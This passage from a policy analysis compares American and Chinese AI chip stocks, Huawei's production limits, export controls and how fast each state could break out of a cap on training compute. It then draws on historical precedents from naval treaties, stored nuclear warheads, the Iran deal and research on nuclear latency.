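China therefore seems to have turned its stockpile into working chips instead of keeping it for an emergency. There could be a secret reserve, but holding one in 2025 and 2026 would have meant leaving chips idle while Chinese AI companies badly needed them.

The United States has a larger reserve without deliberately keeping one, because chips can take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation, according to Epoch AI. If the delay averages two months, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia have been delivered in the United States but are not yet running at any given time, almost as many as China's whole stock. Most of them already have a place in a data center, so a government in a breakout could install them faster but would not gain any chips beyond those already due to be installed.

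### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei's expected 2026 output averages about 73,000 H100-equivalents a month, not far from the 50,000 in the earlier example of a smaller state with working factories. Nvidia's averages 1.9 million a month, over four times the larger state's figure in that example. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the whole year.

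Huawei will probably not be able to keep up even its present rate without foreign parts. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million chips it expects in 2026 by the memory they use:

| Chip and its memory | Number | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, with slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C, with stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
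| Ascend 950DT, with smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only the chips in the first and third rows can stay in production without foreign memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference, when the model reads the prompt, because that stage depends less on memory speed. If only the chips with Chinese HBM are suitable for training, production of training chips falls to about 10,000 H100-equivalents a month. In the earlier example, that would lengthen the smaller state's training run from 4.3 months to 6.6.

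Even 10,000 may be too many. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet and that Huawei has not said where it gets its HBM. But CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is expanding quickly. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028.

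That would narrow the gap in memory much more than the gap in computing. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese factories, and does 2.7 times as much computing with each gigabyte, which gives it almost 200 times as much computing capacity. By 2028 Nvidia's advantage in memory should fall to 11 times, but its advantage in computing per gigabyte should rise to nine times, so it would still have about 100 times as much computing capacity.

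The second number rises because Chinese factories cannot print circuits as finely. The finest circuits require ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which China has been unable to buy since 2018. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking two layers of circuits, but not in an AI chip before 2030.

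Because its circuits are coarser, Huawei also needs larger dies for the same performance, and larger dies are harder to make. Defects occur at random across a wafer, so the yield, or share of dies without defects, falls exponentially as dies get larger. For example, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's phone chips, which measure 137 square millimeters, work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would.

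On that assumption, the yield would be 18% for the 910C's 665-square-millimeter dies and 35% for the 950's 400-square-millimeter dies. This probably explains why Huawei made the dies smaller when it moved production to SMIC, even though the new chip is slower. SMIC's real yields could be quite different, partly because designers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and use the rest.

### Checking the 4% projection

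Anthropic's *2028* (2026) projected that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A widening gap supports Anthropic's case for export controls. The company credits the numbers to an outside analysis without naming its author. The same numbers appear in an analysis McGuire published at the Council on Foreign Relations after the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow some chip sales to China.

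McGuire's 4% and 2% come from a high scenario in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. If it made half as many, its share would be under 3% and then 1%. Anthropic therefore chose the numbers more favorable to Huawei.

Using a separate model based on memory supply, Epoch AI estimates the share at just under 4% for 2026, and no more than 6% at the top of its confidence range. It also estimates that the share could stay around 1% through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese HBM. The two analyses share some inputs, such as the companies' published plans, but they estimate Huawei's production differently, so their agreement is fairly good evidence for the 2026 estimate.

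Current estimates of Huawei's production may be too low, as past ones seem to have been. For 2025, the Commerce Department expected 200,000 Chinese AI chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire used 800,000 as a deliberately extreme case, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many, four times the Commerce Department's figure. If Epoch AI's 2026 estimate were also too low by a factor of four, Huawei would make 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of Nvidia's output. That seems unlikely now that Huawei's stockpile is running out.

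### Most American chips come from Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and, according to Stanford HAI, most of the chips in American data centers. Two of Nvidia's three memory suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The United States therefore controls its installed chips much more securely than its supply of new ones.

This hardly matters in a breakout of a few weeks. In a longer contest, China could try to blockade Taiwan. Taiwan might also stop supplying a state that had broken an agreement, particularly if Taiwan had joined the agreement itself.

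Losing Taiwan would leave the United States with its 29 million H100-equivalents and whatever TSMC's Arizona plant and other factories could add. If 9% of the chips failed each year, as in the earlier table, about 20 million of the 29 million would remain at the end of 2030. In its most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 alone. China could then come close to the American total or pass it. If Taiwan still supplied Nvidia, the same Chinese output would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

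China would suffer from such a crisis as well. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as America's. That estimate covers all chips, though. Export controls already deny China most of the AI chips Taiwan makes, so it has less of that supply to lose.

### Power, construction and the Horinger site

China has plenty of electricity for data centers, and McGuire counts power generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States. Its AI data centers are small because it lacks chips to put in them. American cloud companies were spending about seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs forecasts that this will rise to nine times by 2027.

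The best-documented Chinese example is a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates its capacity from satellite images, cooling equipment, company statements and the chips Huawei had available. It puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data center in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 must therefore have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which is over a third as much computing power as all of China has.

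Horinger is also less power-efficient, needing 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, while an actual H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. China can supply the extra power, but it needs more buildings, transformers and cables for the same training run.

China does not seem to build faster either. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. On average, the buildings there took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and a similar one in Wuhu took 550 days. The largest sites worldwide take less than two years from empty land. One building at Horinger was structurally complete, apart from some cooling towers, in February 2025 but did not start operating until at least 12 months later, which suggests that equipment delayed it more than construction did.

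Epoch AI projects 104,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger by late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. DeepSeek is planning a much larger data center in Inner Mongolia, at one gigawatt. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that existing stocks of chips could not fill it. If the DeepSeek data center used as much power per H100-equivalent as Horinger, it would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Huawei makes in 2026.

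### How export controls could change the ratio

The controls in force in December 2026 are looser in some ways and tighter in others. In January, the BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that the government would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has better memory. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that no H200s had gone to China by late February. If China bought three million in a year, as in McGuire's scenario, its stock would roughly double and the American advantage would fall below five to one.

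The November rule works in the other direction. Besides restricting rented chips, it makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories, which should help to prevent another episode like TSMC's dies, and requires licenses for five more countries where smuggling is likely. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, estimates how many times as much compute the United States would have as Chinese firms could use:

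| | 2027 | 2030, Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, Chinese production grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with access to American clouds | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200s | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group expects an outcome between the two. Its Chinese totals include rented chips, which China would lose in a breakout, so they overstate what China could use then, most of all under looser controls. Strict enforcement raises the 2027 ratio of American to Chinese capacity from six to 12, which implies that rented, smuggled and licensed American chips would otherwise provide about half of the compute available to Chinese firms.

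### One month, one year and five years

The table uses the earlier formula, with 40% utilization and no preparation time. The last row assumes that China could combine about a third of its chips, or a million H100-equivalents, in one training run.

| Chips in the run | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 2.5 days | 25 days | 8 months |
| Horinger | 36 days | 12 months | 10 years |
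| A third of China's chips | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |

**In one month**, the United States would break out faster. It could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run at a single site, whereas China would have to combine chips from many places, some of them smuggled and most of them slower to train on. China's smuggled Nvidia chips alone could finish the run in 44 days if they were all at one site, or in 18 to 100 days across the range of estimates. But if 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a forbidden model, China's Horinger site could nearly do so in a month, and the American lead would shrink to weeks.

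**Within one year**, both states could complete 10^27 FLOP, but the United States would finish months earlier unless China had concentrated its chips. Colossus 2 could complete 10^28 FLOP in that time, while China would need to combine much of its national stock to do so. New production would not help China catch up within the year. At 2026 production rates, the American advantage in total computing over the year would be about ten to one, slightly larger than its initial advantage in chips.

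**Over five years**, the United States still breaks out faster than China in every scenario where Taiwan keeps supplying it, but its advantage could be anywhere from 3:1 to 17:1. If the United States lost its supply from Taiwan early in the period and Chinese production grew fast, China could break out first. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world compute, measured in power, rises from about 11% to 15% by 2031.

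The most important unknown is how much high-bandwidth memory Chinese factories can make, because it accounts for much of the difference between slow and fast growth in Chinese production. If only that growth varies, the 2030 ratio of American to Chinese capacity under strict controls is 17 with slow growth and five with fast growth. Better data on smuggling would only narrow down today's ratio within a range of about seven to 11. For assessing a breakout in the next few months, it would be more useful to know how many of China's Nvidia chips are located where they could train one model together.

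## How rivals treated rearmament capacity in earlier arms agreements

Governments had to judge rivals' unused capacity in earlier arms negotiations over shipyards in the 1920s, warheads in storage after the Cold War, and centrifuges in the 2010s. Theorists also argued about an extreme case in which states had given up nuclear weapons but still knew how to build them.

### Rebuilding as a threat and as a temptation

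In a 1962 article, the economist Thomas Schelling examined deterrence under total disarmament. He argued that states without weapons could still rearm, so the risk of war would depend on who could do it first. Nobody would gain much by starting if a state that started late could still catch up, but every government would be tempted to start at the first sign of trouble if the first to finish could stop the others.

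In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) expected disarmed countries to give in to the temptation to rearm. A dozen or so would keep plans for rebuilding their weapons quickly and would have picked out each other's nuclear facilities as targets in advance. The first to get a few bombs could use them on a rival's laboratories, or threaten to unless the rival let inspectors in to dismantle everything. Schelling also mentioned the more hopeful possibility of an emergency agreement in which both sides rebuilt small arsenals, supervised by the inspectors who had been checking their disarmament.

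Schelling thought it was a mistake to ask simply whether a state "has" the bomb. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army, which it doesn't really, though it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. A better answer would be a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce by what date, and breakout time is the first date on that schedule.

The writer Jonathan Schell drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In *The Abolition* (1984), he proposed that states give up their nuclear weapons but openly keep the means to rebuild them, at an agreed level of readiness. A government considering cheating would know that its rivals could rearm too, so "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint".

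*Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces this idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an early American plan for international control of atomic energy. Its drafters knew that an international authority could not defend its plants against the country they stood in, so they wanted to spread the plants among the major powers. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize those on theirs and would not fall behind. Plan A's data centers abroad are meant to solve a similar problem by putting each state's capacity where its rival can destroy it.

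The political scientist Charles Glaser doubted that such a balance would hold. *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* (Sagan, 2009) summarizes an argument he shares with Schelling, known as the instability of small numbers. States would race to rebuild in a crisis, and the winner could use its weapons with less fear of retaliation because nobody else would have any yet. A few extra bombs hardly matter between two large arsenals. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn had similarly argued in 1960 that cheating that would be trivial between heavily armed states could be decisive in a disarmed world. A hidden stock of chips likewise becomes more valuable once the legal ones are gone.

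Kenneth Waltz objected that factories are no deterrent without finished weapons. A state might finish seizing territory before its victim had rebuilt any weapons, and the victim would then have to decide whether the territory was worth a nuclear war. Responding to a broken training cap with a matching breakout has the same weakness, because it works only if the damage from the first model comes slowly enough for the second to matter.

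Unequal rebuilding speeds make a rearmament race worse. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?* points out that a state that expects to rebuild more slowly than its rival has reason to start sooner in a crisis. In the paper's worked example, the slower state would have to start 231 days before its rival to finish at the same time. If it waited for clear evidence of a breakout, it would already have lost the race. The paper compares this pressure with Germany's in 1914, when the German war plan depended on winning in the west before Russia had finished mobilizing.

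Defenders of disarmament think Schelling exaggerated what a few bombs can do. *Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass, 2009) argues that destroying cities has never won wars, and that governments would weigh the drawbacks before rearming. Bollfrass adds that states that had agreed to disarm would have better relations than today's rivals and a plan for punishing violators with conventional forces. This answer assumes much of what it needs to prove. Schell, who favored abolition, is more candid about enforcement in *The Power of Abolition*, admitting that if Russia broke a disarmament agreement, nobody could do anything about it except rearm.

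Much of this dispute is about the conditions under which states would have little reason to rearm merely because a rival might. Carnegie Endowment's *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* (2016) includes among these conditions that the means of rebuilding can survive an attack. In passages from *Arms and Influence* on the blog Isegoria, Schelling similarly argues that missiles that can survive a first strike depend less on early warning. A state whose data centers and factories could survive sabotage would likewise have less reason to race in a crisis.

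India and Pakistan came closest to testing Schell's idea. In 1993 the director of the CIA said both could assemble nuclear weapons within days. Neither country admitted to having any. They avoided a full-scale war in those years, but in 1998 both tested bombs openly. The arrangement was stable for some years, but it did not stop either government from wanting actual weapons. Since neither had agreed to any limits, their case also provides little evidence of how a treaty would have fared.

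### Why Japan accepted three fifths

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 is the best example of a state signing an unequal agreement because its rival could outbuild it. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships of the time, and to stop most new construction of them for ten years. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

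Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American total because its planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50% larger than the defending fleet. If Japan had 70%, the American fleet would be only 43% larger, which was too little by that standard, but if Japan had 60%, the American fleet would be 67% larger and might win.

Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and Japan's chief delegate, accepted 60% anyway. According to the historian Sadao Asada, Kato reasoned that Japan could not afford a war with the United States, or even a building race. The navy was already taking nearly a third of the national budget. The Americans had offered to scrap 30 capital ships, 15 of them unfinished. Without a treaty, they could complete the unfinished ships and then build more, and Japan would end up with less than 60%.

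Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser, thought American industry was a reason to refuse the terms, because a country that could build so many ships in an emergency did not need a large fleet in peacetime, while Japan would have to fight with what it had. The minister agreed about American capacity but favored the treaty because Japan would lose an arms race without it. Kato Kanji was thinking of a future war, when the treaty would no longer apply.

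This is the same disagreement as the one over equal quotas. If a weaker state expects a race, it will sign if the cap slows its rival, but if it expects the cap to collapse, it will consider the chips and factories that remain.

Japan got little more tonnage, apart from keeping one new battleship, but limits on bases made its smaller share easier to accept. The United States agreed not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, and Japan accepted it for several of its own islands. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. Without a well-defended base in the western Pacific, the American fleet would have had great difficulty fighting near Japan, so its extra ships were less of a threat.

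A rough equivalent for AI would be to leave the larger stock of chips in place but make it slower to convert, for instance with slow connections between groups of chips. This would reduce G, the difference between the two breakout times, without changing what either side owns.

American codebreakers were also reading Japanese telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 60% if it had to, so Washington held out for that number. Ordinarily, neither side knows how large a gap the other will tolerate, and a deal that both would prefer can fail because one of them asks for too much.

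### How the naval treaty ended

The next agreement, signed in London in 1930, dealt with the gap partly through timing. Japan accepted about 60% of American tonnage in heavy cruisers, but the United States agreed to delay starting the last three of its 18 ships. Until those were finished, Japan would have about 72%. The compromise angered many Japanese officers, and a nationalist shot the prime minister later that year. The agreement is still a useful precedent for AI because the two governments negotiated how fast one of them could use its capacity as well as the final totals.

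By 1934 Kato Kanji's side had won the argument in the navy. Japan asked for the same upper limit as the United States and Britain, and both refused. In December it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which freed it from the limits at the start of 1937. Unused American capacity was only one reason for leaving. Japanese officers resented Japan's inferior status, and after the conquest of Manchuria in 1931 the army and its allies had much more influence over foreign policy.

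Japan's planners hoped that quality would make up for numbers. They designed the Yamato class, the largest battleships ever built, partly because they believed that American ships of the same size would be too wide for the Panama Canal and that the United States would need years to respond. But Japan did not get a head start. The United States began building the battleship North Carolina in October 1937, a week before Japan began the Yamato. The North Carolina entered service in April 1941, eight months before the Yamato.

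The Yamato was by far the larger of the two ships, but the comparison still shows what a slow breakout looks like. Each side needed about four years to build its ship, the treaty gave two years' warning, and the United States had already begun to rebuild. Detecting the breakout a few months late would have made hardly any difference.

When Franklin Roosevelt took office in 1933, the US Navy was well below its treaty limits in several types of ship. Congress authorized building up to those limits in 1934, an increase of about 20% in 1938, and a further expansion of about 70% in July 1940. The country already had the shipyards and steel mills, and the buildup began once Congress was willing to pay for it.

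Asada reports that Japanese naval staff expected Japan's naval strength to fall from about 70% of America's in late 1941 to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Navy leaders who had doubted they could win a long war concluded that waiting would make their position worse. The forecast was one reason Japan attacked in December 1941. Another was the American oil embargo, which would leave its fleet short of fuel within a year or two.

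This is close to Fearon's account of a declining state that fights because its rival cannot promise to stay weak, but by then the treaty had been over for almost five years. American capacity became dangerous only after the limits ended, when each new law in Washington shortened the time Japan thought it had.

Battleships were easier to limit by treaty than chips are, for two reasons. A battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign agents could watch, so breakout time was long for everyone. The treaty also limited the ships themselves, and governments sank or scrapped many of those they had to give up. A cap on training that left nine million chips on one side and one million on the other would restrict only how the chips were used, more like letting the United States keep all its battleships if it promised not to use them as warships.

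### Agreements that governments refused

Looking only at signed agreements, such as the Washington treaty between five governments, makes rearmament capacity seem less of an obstacle than it is, because it leaves out rivals who considered each other's capacity and refused to sign. Such capacity was part of the reason for at least two well-documented refusals.

When the League of Nations began preparing a general disarmament conference in the mid-1920s, France argued that any limits should take account of "war potential", including industry and population. The Treaty of Versailles kept Germany's army small, but Germany had more people and a stronger industrial base than France. If both countries had equal armies, Germany could expand its own much faster. Britain and the United States objected that nobody could measure war potential. France then sought security guarantees instead, but never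 got any it considered strong enough. Germany walked out of the conference in October 1933, after Hitler had come to power, and the talks failed.

Pessimists make almost the same argument against equal FLOP quotas that France made about soldiers. Chips would be somewhat easier to count than war potential, since H100-equivalents provide at least a rough common unit. But France also wanted a third party to promise help if Germany broke out of its limits, and no third party could offer the United States or China a comparable guarantee in AI.

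In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The United States would have kept its bombs until international control was working, and its scientists would have kept their experience even after it gave up the bombs. Moscow wanted the weapons destroyed first. If the arrangement had collapsed halfway, the Americans would have known how to build a bomb and the Soviets might not have, because inspectors would have stopped their program. Stalin also wanted his own bomb and did not want to admit inspectors, so the plan might have failed even with equal knowledge on both sides.

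In all these cases, it is hard to tell how much fear of a rival's capacity to rearm influenced a government's decisions. Governments act for several reasons and give the ones that sound best, and a handful of episodes over a century is too few to separate this fear from other causes.

### Stored warheads and Russia's objections

American and Russian nuclear treaties have long limited deployed warheads but not stored ones. A long-range missile can carry several warheads, and a government can reduce its deployed total by moving some of them into storage. It can later reverse the reduction by putting them back on the missiles, which arms controllers call uploading. Each of the 400 American Minuteman III missiles in service under the last treaty carried one warhead but was designed for up to three. Loading them all fully would add as many as 800 warheads.

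The United States kept this option deliberately. Ford, who worked on arms control in the George W. Bush administration, writes that the Clinton administration's 1994 review adopted a "lead and hedge" strategy, under which the United States would lead in reducing its forces but keep warheads it could redeploy if relations worsened. The Bush administration wanted to rely less on stored warheads and more on factories that could make new ones, and the Obama administration took a similar position in 2010. Better factories would let the government dismantle more of its reserve. Washington therefore treated production capacity as a substitute for stockpiled warheads, and chip planners could treat fabrication capacity as a substitute for stockpiled chips in the same way.

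Russia disliked arms reductions that let each side remove warheads but keep the missiles, because the United States had more empty places it could refill. Moscow called this return potential, and objected that reductions meant little if one side could undo them faster. In 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that their next treaty should include measures on destroying warheads, partly to prevent a rapid increase in their number, but they never concluded it. During talks in 2002, Russian officials again wanted reductions to be irreversible, but the Bush administration refused to destroy the warheads it removed.

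Russia still signed the Moscow Treaty that May. The treaty limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012 but did not limit those in storage. Russia's missiles were aging and its deployed force would have shrunk anyway, so even a weak limit on the United States was worth having. Russia could also keep a reserve of its own. New START, signed in 2010, left stored warheads unlimited too, but it capped each side's deployed missiles and bombers at 700. Because warheads need missiles or bombers to carry them, this indirectly limited how many either side could return to service.

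More important, neither side could disarm the other by uploading stored warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2023 that the United States and Russia could each roughly double their deployed arsenals. If the United States had done so first, Russian submarines and mobile missiles could still have destroyed American cities. By Powell's reasoning, war remained too destructive for the gap to matter much, so Russia could keep signing agreements even as it objected to return potential for 20 years.

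It is much less certain that a government could tolerate a rival's head start with chips than with nuclear weapons. Even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, a government might suffer unbearable losses during that head start without being invaded. A suitable cluster of chips can also switch to training in days, while most of the forces limited by the nuclear treaties would take longer to rearm. Warheads could be returned to bombers in days, but reloading submarines would take months, and fully reloading land-based missiles would take longer still.

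Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing the limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The Quincy Institute urged Washington to accept the offer and take steps toward verification. President Trump instead called for a new and better treaty, and New START expired on February 5, 2026 without a replacement. Russia said it would keep to the expired limits as long as the United States did.

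The hedge has therefore become more valuable since the treaty ended, and more alarming to the other side. Without inspections, each government has to infer from satellites and spies whether warheads are coming out of storage.

### The Iran deal and the attacks that followed

Iran is the only recent case in which negotiators set out to lengthen a breakout time, and it had the worst outcome. The 2015 deal raised the official estimate of Iran's breakout time to a year, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

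President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, complaining that it would let Iran "reach the brink of a nuclear breakout". He was referring largely to the deal's expiry dates. The limit on the number of centrifuges was due to end after ten years and the limit on enriched uranium after 15, so Iran could eventually have built up a large capacity without breaking any rule. Trump also objected to Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups in the region, neither of which the deal covered. Supporters of the deal answered that leaving would let Iran build the same capacity years sooner.

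After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal and reimposed sanctions, Iran waited a year for European governments to make up for the lost trade, then exceeded the deal's limits step by step from July 2019. In April 2021, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant, it began enriching uranium to 60%, which is most of the way to weapons grade. By then it had also restricted inspections. Talks on restoring the deal failed in 2022, and by May 2025 Iran's estimated breakout time had fallen to less than a week.

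In March 2025 US intelligence leaders still judged that Iran was not building a weapon, but on June 13 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leadership while Washington and Tehran were negotiating. Nine days later the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a site at Isfahan. When the attacks began, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further, and inspectors could not verify afterwards where it was. UN sanctions returned in September. The United States and Israel attacked again on a much larger scale in February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April, but the amount of enrichment Iran could keep was still in dispute.

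A government can be attacked merely for being able to build a weapon. Iran's short breakout time gave it something to trade in 2015, but ten years later the same kind of capacity made it a target. By then it had neither a bomb to deter an attack nor a deal that gave its enemies another way to limit the program. The deal failed because a new American government thought the permitted capacity too dangerous and the next one could not restore the agreement, not because Iran secretly broke out.

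This suggests that a training cap that expired, or that let the weaker state catch up over time, could draw the same complaint in Washington. But Iran's position was very unlike China's. Only Iran had to limit its enrichment under the deal, while the nuclear powers on the other side kept their arsenals. Israel and the United States could also bomb Iran without risking nuclear retaliation, whereas bombing Chinese data centers would carry that risk.

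### What the statistics find

Political scientists have tried to compare all states that could build a bomb, rather than study single cases. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published the main dataset in 2015. It records every country's uranium-enrichment and plutonium-reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2012, because these plants produce the bomb material that is hardest to get. By this measure, 31 countries acquired the capacity to build a bomb, known as nuclear latency, and only ten of them went on to build weapons. After allowing for other influences, Fuhrmann and Tkach found that states with latency were targeted less often by military threats or attacks.

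In 2017, Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark concluded, more pessimistically, that nuclear latency brings few of the benefits attributed to nuclear weapons and may create problems of its own. A rival can respond to an enrichment plant with sanctions or threats instead of caution.

The two studies are hard to reconcile partly because states do not acquire latency at random. A state with dangerous enemies has more reason to build an enrichment plant, so latent states may face many threats even if the plants deter some of them, which would hide a real benefit. But many latent states, such as Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, are also American allies. The United States may be deterring their enemies, which would make latency seem to help even if it does not. Researchers can adjust for alliances and past conflicts, but there are few latent states, and a different choice of measures can easily change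 the result.

Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) studies bargaining instead of deterrence. It compares how countries including Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran used their nuclear programs to get concessions from Washington. A state bargains best with a moderate capacity, because with too little it cannot convincingly threaten to build the bomb, and with too much it has trouble convincing anyone that it will stop once it has won concessions. Ford gives a mild example from Japan. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the American secretary of state hurried to Tokyo to reaffirm the alliance, partly because Japan could have built its own bomb.

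If Volpe's argument carries over, a state that can finish a forbidden model in 29 days may be too close to having one for its promises to reassure anyone. A state that needs 260 days gives a rival more time to check that it has stopped. The stronger state would then have a reason to accept slower connections or a smaller chip stock, since its spare capacity would otherwise hinder the bargain it wanted. But the states Volpe studied were mostly bargaining with a much stronger power, and a superpower with the larger stock might see no need to reassure its rival.

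Fuhrmann returned to the subject in 2024 with *Influence without Arms*, which combines new statistical tests with case studies. It describes several ways latency could deter. A state might respond to pressure by building a bomb, it might build one during a war and use it later, or its enemies might suspect that it already had one. Fuhrmann finds that latency can deter and bring influence, but can also lead to arms races and preventive attacks. Much depends on restraint, because a country that has the technology and appears content not to use it is safer than one that seems to be working toward a weapon.

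This partly explains why the earlier studies disagree, because an average over Japan and Iran describes neither country. It also fits a study of attacks on nuclear programs from 1941 to 2000 by Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, the political scientist quoted earlier on the AI race. A government's view of its rival mattered more than the size of the rival's program. They found that governments were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a state that they had fought before, that was highly autocratic, or that had a very different foreign policy from their own.

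Restraint would be harder to recognize with chips than with plutonium. Japan can show inspectors that its plutonium is in civilian storage, and it has no peaceful reason to shape it into a bomb core. A company that moves chips from serving customers to reinforcement learning may be improving a permitted product or preparing a forbidden one. The inspections described earlier would help tell the two apart, though they are less mature than nuclear safeguards.

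The datasets also count states that could build nuclear weapons, whose effects everyone knew after 1945. Nobody has seen a forbidden AI model, so a government could not judge how much to fear a rival's latent compute. And the statistics on nuclear latency mostly compare countries with some capacity to countries with none, whereas the United States and China both have a great deal. The closest parallel to a mutual cap is the agreement between Argentina and Brazil. Both had enrichment programs, and in 1991 they jointly renounced nuclear weapons and set up a shared agency that has inspected both countries' facilities ever since. The precedent is encouraging, but it involves only one pair of states, and their relations had already improved a good deal.
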